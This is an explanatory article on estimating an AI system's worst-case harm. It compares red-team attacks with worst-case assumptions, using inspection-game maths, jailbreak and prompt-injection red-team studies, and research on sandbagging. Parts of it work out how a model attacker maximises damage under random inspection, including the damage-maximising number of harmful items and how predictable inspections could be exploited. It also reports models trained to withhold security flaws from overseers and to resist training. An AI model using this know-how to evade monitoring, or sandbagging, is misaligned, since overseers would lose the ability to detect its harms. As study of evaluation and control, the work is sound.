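# Worst-case assumptions in place of red-team attacks in AI safety evaluation

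## Two ways to estimate the worst an AI system could do

A safety evaluation of an AI system estimates how much harm the system could do in a given setting and how much the safeguards around it would reduce that harm. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and often again after release. The results help determine what work the model may do and how closely people must monitor it. They can also be used in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe.

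Who the attacker is depends on the evaluation. Shah and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, distinguish misuse, in which a user tells the system to do harm, from misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. An evaluator testing for misalignment has to treat the evaluated model (the AI system whose possible harm is in question) as a possible adversary. The evaluator asks how bad things could get if the model wanted to do damage, but doesn't have to believe that it does.

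An evaluator can estimate the most damage an AI system could do in two ways. One is to have a red team attack the system as well as it can and measure the damage. The other is to assume the model has certain abilities, such as knowing every safeguard, and calculate the most damage that anything with those abilities could do. An ability assumed in this way, without testing whether the model has it, is called a worst-case assumption. The measured figure tends to be too low and the calculated one too high.

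### The red team and its attack policy

A red team is the people or programs that play the attacker in an evaluation. To test for misuse, they act as hostile users. To test for harm from the model itself, they work out what it would do if it were trying to cause harm, then instruct or train a model to do that. The evaluator measures how much damage gets past the safeguards.

The red team supplies an attack policy, which is a full rule for when and how the attacker acts. A policy covers more than a single attack, such as hiding one flaw in one program. It also specifies how many programs get a flaw, which ones, and what the attacker does after nearly being caught. The damage can depend far more on those choices than on how good any one attack is.

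Suppose a model writes items, such as short programs, in batches of 100. A person inspects each item with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so she reads ten items per batch on average. She recognises any harm in what she reads. If she finds even one harmful item, she withdraws the whole batch and it does no damage. If she finds none, the batch goes into use and each harmful item in it does one unit of damage.

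Write d for the detection probability, the chance that she catches one particular harmful item. Here d = 0.1. A batch with m harmful items gets through only if she misses all m of them, which happens with probability (1 − d)^m, and it then costs m units. So the expected damage is

m(1 − d)^m.

A red team that tries one harmful item per batch reports 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 units, and one that tries two reports 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. With all 100 items harmful, the figure is about 0.003, because such a batch almost never gets through. The three cases differ only in the policy; each harmful item does the same damage, and the inspector is equally careful. The most damaging number of harmful items is between 2 and 100, so a red team that stops at one or two does not find it.

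Suppose the red team does stop at one, and reports 0.9. The evaluator then knows that the worst case is at least 0.9 units per batch, provided the model could do what the red team did, but she has no upper bound. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an evaluation searches for inputs that bring out harmful behaviour, the worst behaviour it finds is only a lower bound on the model's worst case. Part of the reason is that a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

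Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that nobody will misuse a system to cause harm if the developer's own red team can't, since a real attacker may put in much more effort than the developer did. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) treats the strength of the evidence from a red team's failed search for harm as something that can be calculated.

### A floor, a ceiling and the true figure between them

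Call the set of all attack policies that the evaluated model could carry out P. The red team's best policy is r, and D(p) is the expected damage of a policy p with the safeguards in place. Now let the evaluator write down her worst-case assumptions, and let Q be the set of all policies that those assumptions allow. Then

D(r) ≤ max D(p) over P ≤ max D(p) over Q.

The middle term is the true worst-case risk, which nobody observes. The left term is a lower bound on that risk, and the right term is an upper bound if the assumptions hold. Since r is a member of P, it cannot do more damage than the most damaging policy in P. Every member of P is also in Q, so the most damaging policy in Q does at least as much damage as the most damaging one in P.

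With a red team, most of the evaluator's work is searching for an attack policy, and a better search may raise the estimate of the worst case. If she instead makes assumptions about what an attacker can do, she solves a maximisation problem, on paper or by computer, and her remaining work is to defend those assumptions. She does not need to find out how good the model is at choosing among its options, because the maximum already includes the best choice.

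Each inequality has its own condition, though, and it's easy to lose one of them without noticing.

The inequality on the left requires that the model be able to carry out policy r. Suppose human specialists write the harmful items in the batch example, but the model isn't skilled enough to write anything that does damage. The true worst case is then zero, and the red team's 0.9 reflects the specialists' skill rather than the model's. To get a real lower bound, an evaluator has to have the model produce the harmful items itself, or show that it could.

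The inequality on the right requires Q to contain everything the model could do, with the damage of each policy counted in full or overstated. An upper bound that meets this condition is called sound, meaning that it lies at or above the true worst-case risk. If the inspector in the example misses half of the harmful items she inspects, the true detection probability is 0.05. An upper bound calculated with 0.1 then understates the damage of every harmful policy and may lie below the worst case, however intelligent the model is assumed to be.

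Red teams that get extra help fall between these two conditions. An affordance is anything an attacker is able or allowed to use, such as information, access, time or retries, and evaluators often give red teams more affordances than the real attacker would have. Shah and colleagues would give a red team for misuse full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosen the safeguards' thresholds, to make up for the red team's smaller effort. Che and colleagues argue for tests harsher than normal use by analogy with buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the intended load. This seems like good practice, but the resulting figure may exceed the true worst case, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. It isn't an upper bound either, because a better red team with the same affordances might do more damage. The chain guarantees only that the figure cannot exceed the maximum over Q, as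 long as Q allows everything the red team received.

### Soundness is cheap, and slack is what it costs

A sound upper bound is easy to get. In the batch example, the evaluator can assume that the inspector never catches anything, so all 100 items may be harmful and the upper bound is 100 units. Together with the red team's result, this places the true worst case between 0.9 and 100, which is correct but nearly useless. The gap between a sound upper bound and the true worst-case risk is called slack, and most of the skill in this kind of evaluation lies in removing slack while keeping the bound sound. For example, the evaluator could assume that the inspector achieves d = 0.1 and let the attacker choose only m.

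Research on image classifiers provides a fully worked example of the chain. The attacker may change each pixel of a picture by at most a small amount ε, and wins if the classifier then picks a wrong label. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) assume the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. They use the margin, which is the wrong label's score minus the right label's, and is positive when the attack works. No attack can produce a larger margin than the optimal attack, but computing the optimal attack on a neural network is infeasible, so they compute an upper bound on its margin.

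Raghunathan and colleagues get the bound by giving the attacker more freedom than changing the picture allows. The network contains units that respond to changes in the picture, each with a slope between 0 and 1, and the combination of slopes depends on the picture. Their method drops that dependence and lets the attacker set every slope freely, even if no permitted picture produces the combination. The resulting problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so the method expands the attacker's options again, to a set over which a computer can find the maximum. For a network with one hidden layer that mislabels 4.2% of unaltered handwritten digits, the method certifies that no attack with ε = 0.1 can push the error above 35%.

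The certificate doesn't include an attack that reaches 35%, and there may be none, so we can't tell from the certificate alone how much of the gap is slack. For a simple linear classifier, however, the attacker does best by shifting every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction favours the wrong label, and this attack reaches the calculated ceiling exactly. In general, the slack is zero if the attacker could actually carry out the policy that attains the maximum over Q.

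Engineers who build real-time systems, such as engine-control software, have a similar problem. They need to know a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on given hardware. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, surveys the methods for estimating it. One is to run the program on many inputs and record the longest time. This was the common method in most of industry when the survey was written, but it generally underestimates the worst case because it covers only some of the possible runs. Another is to analyse the code without running it, over a set of routes through the program that includes every possible route and also some that no input ever triggers, for instance because they would need two contradictory conditions to hold. These impossible routes are one reason the estimate can be too high. To reduce it, the analyst has to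 recognise that a route is impossible and exclude it. Similarly, an evaluator of AI models needs a reason to think the model lacks an ability before she stops assuming that the attacker has it.

Wilhelm and colleagues also describe how, on some processors, assuming the worst at every step and adding up the results can give a total below the true worst case. For example, fetching an instruction that is missing from the processor's fast memory takes extra time, so a cautious analyst might assume that it is always missing. But on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, this delay can make the whole program finish sooner, because it keeps the processor from loading instructions based on a wrong prediction and then having to discard them.

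The same mistake is possible in the batch example. With the inspector at work, assuming that every item is harmful gives 0.003 units, far below what the red team measured with a single item, even though it sounds like the most pessimistic assumption about the model. A worst-case assumption has to widen the attacker's choice. If it instead fixes the attacker's behaviour to whatever looks worst, the resulting ceiling can be lower than the floor.

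### The three assumptions

Three worst-case assumptions matter most when the possible attacker is an AI model. Full knowledge means the model knows every safeguard and its settings but can't predict random choices. For example, it knows that the inspector checks one item in ten, but not which items she will pick. The best attack rate means the model attacks at the rate that maximizes expected damage. Perfect cooperation, also called perfect collusion, means all copies of the model act as one agent with one aim, so a hundred copies writing one item each can do anything a single author of the whole batch could.

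AI control is a field that studies how to limit the harm from a model even if the model intends harm. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes how evaluations in this field already make some conservative assumptions in the red team's favor.

Granting more in the worst-case assumptions reduces usefulness, the amount and quality of work that people still get from the model once the safeguards are in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's performance or usefulness among the challenges for policymakers. Slack makes the trade-off worse, since the developer gives up usefulness to protect against attacks that cannot happen. Suppose she will accept two units of expected damage per batch. The red team's 0.9 is below that limit, so she deploys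 the model. If the same red team had tried three harmful items, it would have reported 3 × 0.729, or about 2.19, and she would not have deployed it. Under the crude ceiling of 100, she would not deploy the model whatever the red team found, nor would she deploy a model that would never write a harmful item.

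## What a failed search for attacks shows

Suppose the red team in the batch example works for a month and never gets a harmful item into use. It reports zero damage, and the developer, who accepts up to two units per batch, deploys the model. Zero is a correct lower bound on risk, but a useless one, because damage can't be negative. The failed search may still be evidence that the worst case is small, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search would have failed against a dangerous model.

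### Counting trials without a failure

The easiest search to analyse is a fixed test, in which the evaluator gives the model n prompts and counts the harmful outputs. If each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs is (1 − p)^n. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public test set.

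Kaur turns this into a measure of evidence by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is p, which is too high. Under the other it is rp, which is acceptable, with r between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its chance under the bad hypothesis divided by its chance under the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

The evaluator multiplies her earlier odds that the rate is too high by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. If she wants Λ to be no larger than some threshold τ, she takes logarithms and solves for n:

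n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

The approximation works when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p.

If the harm rate is either 1% or an acceptable 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean trials the odds have halved, and after 458 they have fallen by a factor of ten. AdvBench is large enough for either number of trials. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because a test of ordinary size shifts the odds for harms this common.

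The required number grows in proportion to 1/p, though. Halving the odds takes 1,386 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 13,862 at 1 in 10,000. To find out where testing stops being informative, fix the largest number of trials the evaluator can afford, N, and solve for p:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this boundary is 0.693/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm rate is lower than that, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds. The choice of r matters little here, since the boundary only drops to about 0.7 in 100,000 against a perfectly harmless alternative (r = 0). A model that does harm at that lower rate will do so about 70 times in ten million tasks.

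Halving the odds is also a modest requirement. Kaur derives τ from the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, then the evaluator should deploy only if Λ is at most τ = 1/(LO). With even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, reaching that threshold takes 92,097 clean trials.

A clean result puts an upper limit on the average rate of harm over prompts like those in the test. After n clean trials, that rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, a result often called the rule of three, which Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). For 520 prompts the exact limit is 0.57%. This doesn't limit the worst case, because a model that does harm only in a situation the test leaves out passes every trial and may then do harm constantly in use.

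Even for the average, the raw number of test prompts can overstate the evidence, because many prompts are variations on each other. If prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones.

The difference between a failure rate and a worst case is clearest when a test finds a failure. Suppose 520 trials produce exactly one harmful output. The evaluator would expect about five at a 1% rate and between two and three at a 0.5% rate, so the single failure favors the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. But the same output also proves that the model can do this harm, so any claimed upper bound on the worst case that rules the harm out is wrong.

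### Telling dangerous systems from safe ones

A red team reads the model's responses, changes its approach and concentrates on whatever seems to work, so its prompts aren't a random sample. Kaur extends the formula to such searches by replacing the two harm rates with two success rates for the search as a whole. The first, q₁, is the chance that the search produces harm when the model is dangerous, and the second, q₀, is the chance that it does so when the risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n failed searches is then [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

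Suppose a search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀ = 0.1). One failed search then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, a ninefold reduction. When the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to achieve the same reduction. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, each failure multiplies the odds by only 0.1/0.15, and five failures in a row reduce them less than one failure did in the first case. If q₀ is also 0.9, a failed search leaves the odds unchanged.

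These rates are illustrations, since Kaur did not measure any actual red team, but the lesson is general. Evaluators usually report a success rate, which corresponds to q₁ alone, but they need the difference between q₁ and q₀. They also need to count each independent search as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one search. A second trial requires someone to start from the beginning without knowing what the expert learned.

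To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, which is a model she knows to be dangerous in the relevant way. She runs the red team on it and records how often the red team succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report this rate.

A reference model helps only if it resembles the model under test, and there may be nothing similar to the most capable new model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower limits on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. A model that succeeds at a task certainly has the ability, but when it fails, the evaluator has no principled way to tell whether she has elicited its best performance.

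In their example, GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of software flaw and succeeded in 5% of cases. A different team later gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. The 5% therefore largely reflected how the first evaluators had set up the test.

Kaur's arithmetic weakens the argument slightly. If the evaluator has measured a high q₁ and a low q₀, a failed search is strong evidence, though never proof. But the evaluator still has to assume that a rate measured on an older or specially built model also holds for a new model, which may be more capable.

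Barnett and Thiergart think a failed search for attacks can, in principle, be good evidence about misuse if the evaluators are better at finding attacks than the attackers they are worried about. Extra affordances, such as permission to retrain the model, can give evaluators that advantage. They don't have it when the attacker is the model itself, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out.

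### When the attacker is stronger than the red team

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) contains some data on how much a weaker attacker misses. The researchers had language models try to jailbreak other language models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests that they should refuse. They tested over 600 pairings, with 22 attackers and 29 targets. For each pair, they ran existing automated methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the success rate of the best method. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

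Averaged over the targets, attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success fell as the target's score rose, slowly while the target scored below the strongest attacker and quickly once it was ahead.

Panfilov and colleagues summarise this with a straight line. They convert each exam score p into its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and define the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. The log-odds of a successful attack are about 1.73 × gap − 0.79, taking the median over targets. On this line, an attacker with the same exam score as its target succeeds on about 31% of the requests. To forecast human performance, they treat a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. Against a target that scores 95%, this person's predicted success rate is about 11%, and it falls further as target models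 improve.

When the evaluator is testing for harm from the model itself, the red team stands in for the model. Stronger attackers do better against the same safeguards, so if the model is more capable than the red team, the red team's best result probably understates what the model could do. A report of no successful attack is also less informative in that case, because a weak red team would often fail even if the safeguards were only good enough to stop weak attackers.

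The forecast about human red-teamers is about misuse, a different problem in which the evaluated model is the target. It predicts that a person of fixed ability will find it harder and harder to talk a new model into anything. This is reassuring about that person, but the evaluator can't use it to estimate how much damage the model could do as an attacker, and it provides little reassurance about misuse by someone with a stronger model to help.

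Four early Llama models, three versions of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3 model tested at the time of its first release, do not fit the pattern. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the forecast. The researchers suspect that safety training made the difference, because Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests and the Llama 3 model appears to have been trained on attacks. Special training might also help a weak attacker do much better than its exam score suggests, although attackers trained this way have often done poorly against targets they hadn't trained on.

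Jailbreaking is also a fairly specific skill. Success correlated most strongly with the attackers' scores in the social sciences, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering, so persuasion may be a large part of it. In the batch example, a model that hides flaws has to write a convincing flaw and choose how many items to spoil, but it has nobody to persuade. More capable models are probably better at this too, but the jailbreak results don't show how much better.

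### Automated red teams that keep pace

If human red teams fall behind, developers can build red teams from AI models, and these improve as the models do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained from its model GPT-5.5. The training took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses on reinforcement learning for a recent production model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training process strengthens whatever earns a reward.

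GPT-Red mostly practised prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Training rewarded GPT-Red for attacks that worked, and rewarded a varied group of defending models for resisting the attacks and finishing their own tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

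Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition held in 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it had to write attacks without testing them. GPT-Red, which could test its attacks on the target first, succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans. Some of that lead comes from being able to practise, since GPT-5.5 also improved a good deal when it could do the same.

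OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't show GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it doesn't consider. They add that it has had less training on images, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks. These limits affect how to interpret GPT-Red's 4% success rate against GPT-5.6, as does GPT-5.6's training on GPT-Red's attacks, which partly explains the low rate. On sets of strong attacks, tasks and domains kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, which is good progress but well below 96%.

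Automated attackers can also miss whole types of attack. In preliminary experiments, an attacker that trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different defenders helped. An evaluator who knew only the narrow attacker's success rate could easily have concluded that the target was robust, when the attacker had simply tried too few types of attack.

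Even so, GPT-Red is a serious answer to the worry that the attacker lacks skill. OpenAI built it from the immediate predecessor of the models it was meant to protect, so the capability gap between them was small.

### A red team that may not be trying

The evaluator can completely close the gap in skill between the red team and the evaluated model by having the model, or another copy of it, play the red team. However, a model with hidden harmful aims has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and report that it found no attacks.

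Kaur notes that sandbagging makes a clean result worth less than her formula implies, and that a model may settle on one strategy for the whole test once it recognises that it is under test. A small extension of her calculation gives the size of the loss. Suppose a damaging attack exists, and the model would find it with probability q in each search if it tried. Let s be the probability that the model holds back in every search. If no damaging attack exists, every search fails. The likelihood ratio of n failed searches is

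Λ = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)^n.

More searches shrink (1 − q)^n but don't change s, so Λ never falls below s. If q = 0.9 and the model is certain to try, one failed search cuts the odds tenfold and two cut them a hundredfold. If there is a 50% chance that the model holds back, a thousand failed searches can at most halve the odds.

So the evaluator needs separate evidence that the model is performing as well as it can. This is hard to get because underperformance is relative to the model's true capability. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this capability may be unknown.

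Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built something close to a dishonest red team. They trained a model to look for security flaws in code but withhold those in categories that a weaker overseer, played by a smaller model, would probably miss. The trained model reported 92.5% of the flaws in categories the overseer usually finds, and none in the harder categories. The model they started from had found 71% of the harder flaws, and the trained model's hidden reasoning still identified them about as often. The overseer questioned the trained model for ten rounds and recovered none of the withheld flaws.

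An overseer in this position can spot-check only the easier flaws, on which the model looks competent. Finke and colleagues list red-teaming among the hard-to-verify jobs that AI companies increasingly give to models. An evaluator would have little reason to doubt such a report.

Enough further training, even on unrelated conversations, removed the behaviour, and the model went back to reporting hard flaws. The researchers had trained the behaviour into the model themselves, knowing most of the methods they would later use against it.

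Training also gave the best results in a contest that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, and a team of investigators tried to identify them. The investigators classified only one of the five correctly by questioning the models and examining their internal activity, and two when they could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the investigators still had trouble telling them apart.

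Restoring performance would be enough for an evaluator who only wants the model's best work, but it requires a correct demonstration. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with known answers, and demonstrations from other tasks did not reliably help. For a red team, the correct answer is the most damaging attack, which is what the evaluator is trying to find. Barnett and Thiergart made the same objection to using fine-tuning to counter sandbagging. Fine-tuning may work for known kinds of attack, but nobody can supply examples of undiscovered ones.

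Training on imperfect examples may partly work. The most effective method that Finke and colleagues tried was to train the model on the weak overseer's own answers to the hard cases. A very small amount of this training did not change their model's behavior, but slightly more did. It is harder to know whether the model would then perform as well as it can on a task whose best answer nobody knows.

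GPT-Red learned to attack through reinforcement learning, which needs no examples but does require the model to try. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) explains that if a model never takes the actions that would earn a high reward, training has nothing to strengthen. In one common algorithm, the reward signal vanishes when all attempts in a group earn the same reward. The researchers trained models to hold back on certain biosecurity and AI-research tasks, and these models resisted reinforcement learning while performing normally on related tasks. A red-team model would show no improvement during training if it held back in this way, or if it tried honestly against excellent safeguards.

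Jang and colleagues also found that monitors could catch the models, in some cases from their actions alone, and that fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the missing skill. When current frontier models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back, but they showed little tendency to act on such plans.

For present models, then, s may well be small. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) cites evidence that these models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests for sabotage by a model working as a research assistant at an AI company. The tests vary whether the research concerns the model itself. A model that red-teams itself is in a similar position,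 because a successful attack may lead the developer to retrain or restrict it.

If those tests find no problems, the evaluator can lower her estimate of s, but a model that recognises the tests may behave well in them too. She can still put the evaluated model on the red team, because any attack it finds raises the lower bound on risk, whatever its motives. If it finds none, that doesn't show that it tried.

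## Assuming the attacker knows the safeguards and attacks at the best rate

If an evaluator can't be sure that the red team was skilled enough, or that it tried, she can estimate the damage without using its attacks. She assumes that the attacker knows how the safeguards work and responds in the most damaging way. The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, and the assumption that the attacker chooses the best attack rate comes from game theory, where the study of inspections grew out of Cold War arms control.

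### Everything except the key

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published it in 1883 as one of six rules for military ciphers. The key is a short secret that selects one of the many ways a cipher can scramble a message. An army can't keep the whole design of a cipher secret for long, because the enemy captures equipment and bribes people, but the key is much easier to protect and to change after a leak.

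Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that the enemy knows every transformation the system can apply and the probability of each key. Shannon calls this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He adds that the assumption can also cover an enemy who is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, because the designer can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key and give each one a probability.

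In the batch example, the system is the inspection rule and the key is the random draw that decides which items the inspector opens. Giving the model the full rule leaves d at 0.1 as long as the draw stays secret.

Shannon notes that a cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can reverse it. An inspection with predictable draws has the same weakness. If the model can work out in advance which ten or so items the inspector will open, it can make the other 90 or so harmful, causing about 90 units of damage with no risk that she withdraws the batch. The draw is therefore the one thing the inspector has to keep unpredictable, and the simplest way is to make it after the model has finished the batch.

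### What the odds are worth to the attacker

The inspector may still seem better off keeping the odds secret. We can use game theory on a smaller example to show how much, if anything, she would gain by doing so.

Suppose the inspector has time to open only one of two items, and the attacker can make only one of them harmful. Harm in item A does three units of damage if she misses it, and harm in item B does one. If she always opens A, an attacker who knows this harms B and does one unit of damage. If she always opens B, the attacker harms A and does three. If she instead opens A with probability x, the expected damage is 3(1 − x) when the attacker harms A and x when it harms B. These are equal at x = 3/4, where the expected damage is 0.75 whichever item the attacker picks, so knowing her plan doesn't help the attacker.

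Keeping her plan secret doesn't help her, because an attacker who knows nothing about it can also get 0.75. The attacker spoils A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. The average damage is then 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 if she opens A and 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 if she opens B.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, as long as each side has finitely many options and may randomise. Write L(x, y) for the expected damage when the inspector follows the randomised plan x and the attacker follows y. The minimax theorem is

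min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y).

The attacker chooses after learning the inspector's plan on the left side, and the inspector chooses after learning the attacker's plan on the right. Extra information can't hurt whoever has it, so the left side is at least as large as the right, and von Neumann showed that the two are equal. The two optimal plans form an equilibrium, in which neither the attacker nor the inspector could do better by changing only their own plan.

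This works only if the inspector randomises optimally. If she opens A half the time, an informed attacker always spoils A and does 1.5 units, while an attacker following the 1/4 and 3/4 plan still does only 0.75. The theorem also assumes the attacker knows only the odds, so it gives no protection if the draw itself leaks. An attacker who learns each draw in advance spoils whichever item she is about to skip and does 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 units, even though her odds are optimal.

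Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, study this problem for utilities such as gas companies, which have too few detectors to watch a whole pipe network. In their game, the attacker can hit several components at once and spread the attacks out. They prove that both sides must then randomise in any equilibrium, and that every component must have some chance of being watched. The batch example shows why. Suppose the inspector never opens the last 20 items and spends the time on the other 80. Her chance of opening each of those 80 rises from 0.1 to 0.125, but an attacker who knows her rule puts 20 harmful items at the end and does 20 units of damage every time.

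### The most damaging number of harmful items

Knowing the odds, the attacker still has to decide how much harm to attempt. Adding one more harmful item to a batch that has m of them multiplies the expected damage, m(1 − d)^m, by

[(m + 1)/m] × (1 − d).

The first factor reflects the extra damage if the batch gets through, and the second reflects the extra risk that it doesn't. Their product is above 1 when m is less than (1 − d)/d, which is 9 when d = 0.1. The expected damage therefore rises up to nine harmful items, is the same at ten, and falls after that.

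| Harmful items | Chance the batch gets through | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.19 |
| 6 | 53% | 3.19 |
| 9 | 39% | 3.49 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.49 |
| 15 | 21% | 3.09 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.43 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.26 |

For a general formula, treat m as a continuous quantity and take the logarithm of the damage, ln m + m ln(1 − d). Its derivative is 1/m + ln(1 − d), which is zero at

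m = −1/ln(1 − d).

For d = 0.1 this is 9.49, between nine and ten as expected. The damage formula then gives a worst case of m/e, or 3.49 units. When d is small, −ln(1 − d) is close to d, so the most damaging number of harmful items is roughly 1/d and the worst case is roughly 1/(ed). Halving the inspection rate therefore roughly doubles the worst case. The formula needs adjusting at the extremes. If d is below 1%, the attacker runs out of items before reaching the peak, so it spoils all 100. If d is above one half, a single harmful item is the best choice.

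At the attacker's best rate, a batch gets through with probability 1/e, about 37%, whatever d is. The inspector withdraws the rest, nearly two batches out of three. That rate would be a strange choice for anyone told to avoid detection.

A red team with those instructions would probably stay near the top of the table. With one harmful item, it would understate the worst case by a factor of almost four. A red team that used fifty would understate it by a factor of more than thirteen. But any number from six to fifteen comes within 12% of the worst case, so a red team that tried a handful of rates would get close.

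The calculation finds the worst case using only d, without running any attacks. It also covers attackers who vary the number of harmful items from batch to batch, because an average over rows of the table can't exceed the largest row. The worst case of 3.49 units per batch exceeds the two units the developer accepts, so she has to inspect a larger share or not deploy the model.

### What a discovery undoes

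Spoiling nine or ten items is best for the attacker only because the inspector withdraws the whole batch if she finds one harmful item. Suppose she instead removes only the harmful items she finds and puts the rest into use. Each harmful item then does 0.9 units of harm on average, regardless of the others, so the attacker spoils all 100 and does 90 units on average. The same reasoning applies to the attacker in the pipe network, and Dahan and colleagues show that in equilibrium it uses every attack it has.

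Many real inspections fall in between, because a discovery ends the violations but can't reverse the earlier ones. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses this case for arms control. An inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and in each period a state can commit a violation, such as diverting some nuclear material. If she inspects in the same period, she catches the violation and the game ends, but the state keeps its earlier gains. The gains can differ between violations, and the largest may come from diverting the last of the material needed for a bomb.

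In a game with 100 periods and ten inspections, a violator gains one unit for each successful violation, and being caught ends the game but carries no other penalty. The inspector's optimal plan is to choose the ten periods uniformly at random. A violator who violates in every period until caught then gains (100 − 10)/(10 + 1), or about 8.2 units, on average. Skipping periods doesn't raise this average, because being caught later doesn't take away earlier gains.

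If one item or period in ten is inspected, the worst case can be about 3.5, 8.2 or 90 units, depending on the rule for what is undone when an attack is discovered. The evaluator has to redo the maximisation for each rule.

In von Stengel's game, the inspector doesn't need to know the attack rate to choose her plan. Her optimal probabilities are the same however many violations the other side intends and however much each is worth, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. Dahan and colleagues similarly find that the share of attacks the defender detects in equilibrium doesn't depend on the number of attacks, as long as the attacker has few enough to spread them fully.

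### Equilibrium rates and best responses

Game theory also gives a different violation rate, and an evaluator who mistakes it for the best attack rate will get an upper bound that is too low. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) presents a simple inspection game in which this different rate appears. An individual decides whether to violate a rule while an inspector decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice. In each cell of the table below, the individual's payoff comes first.

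| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

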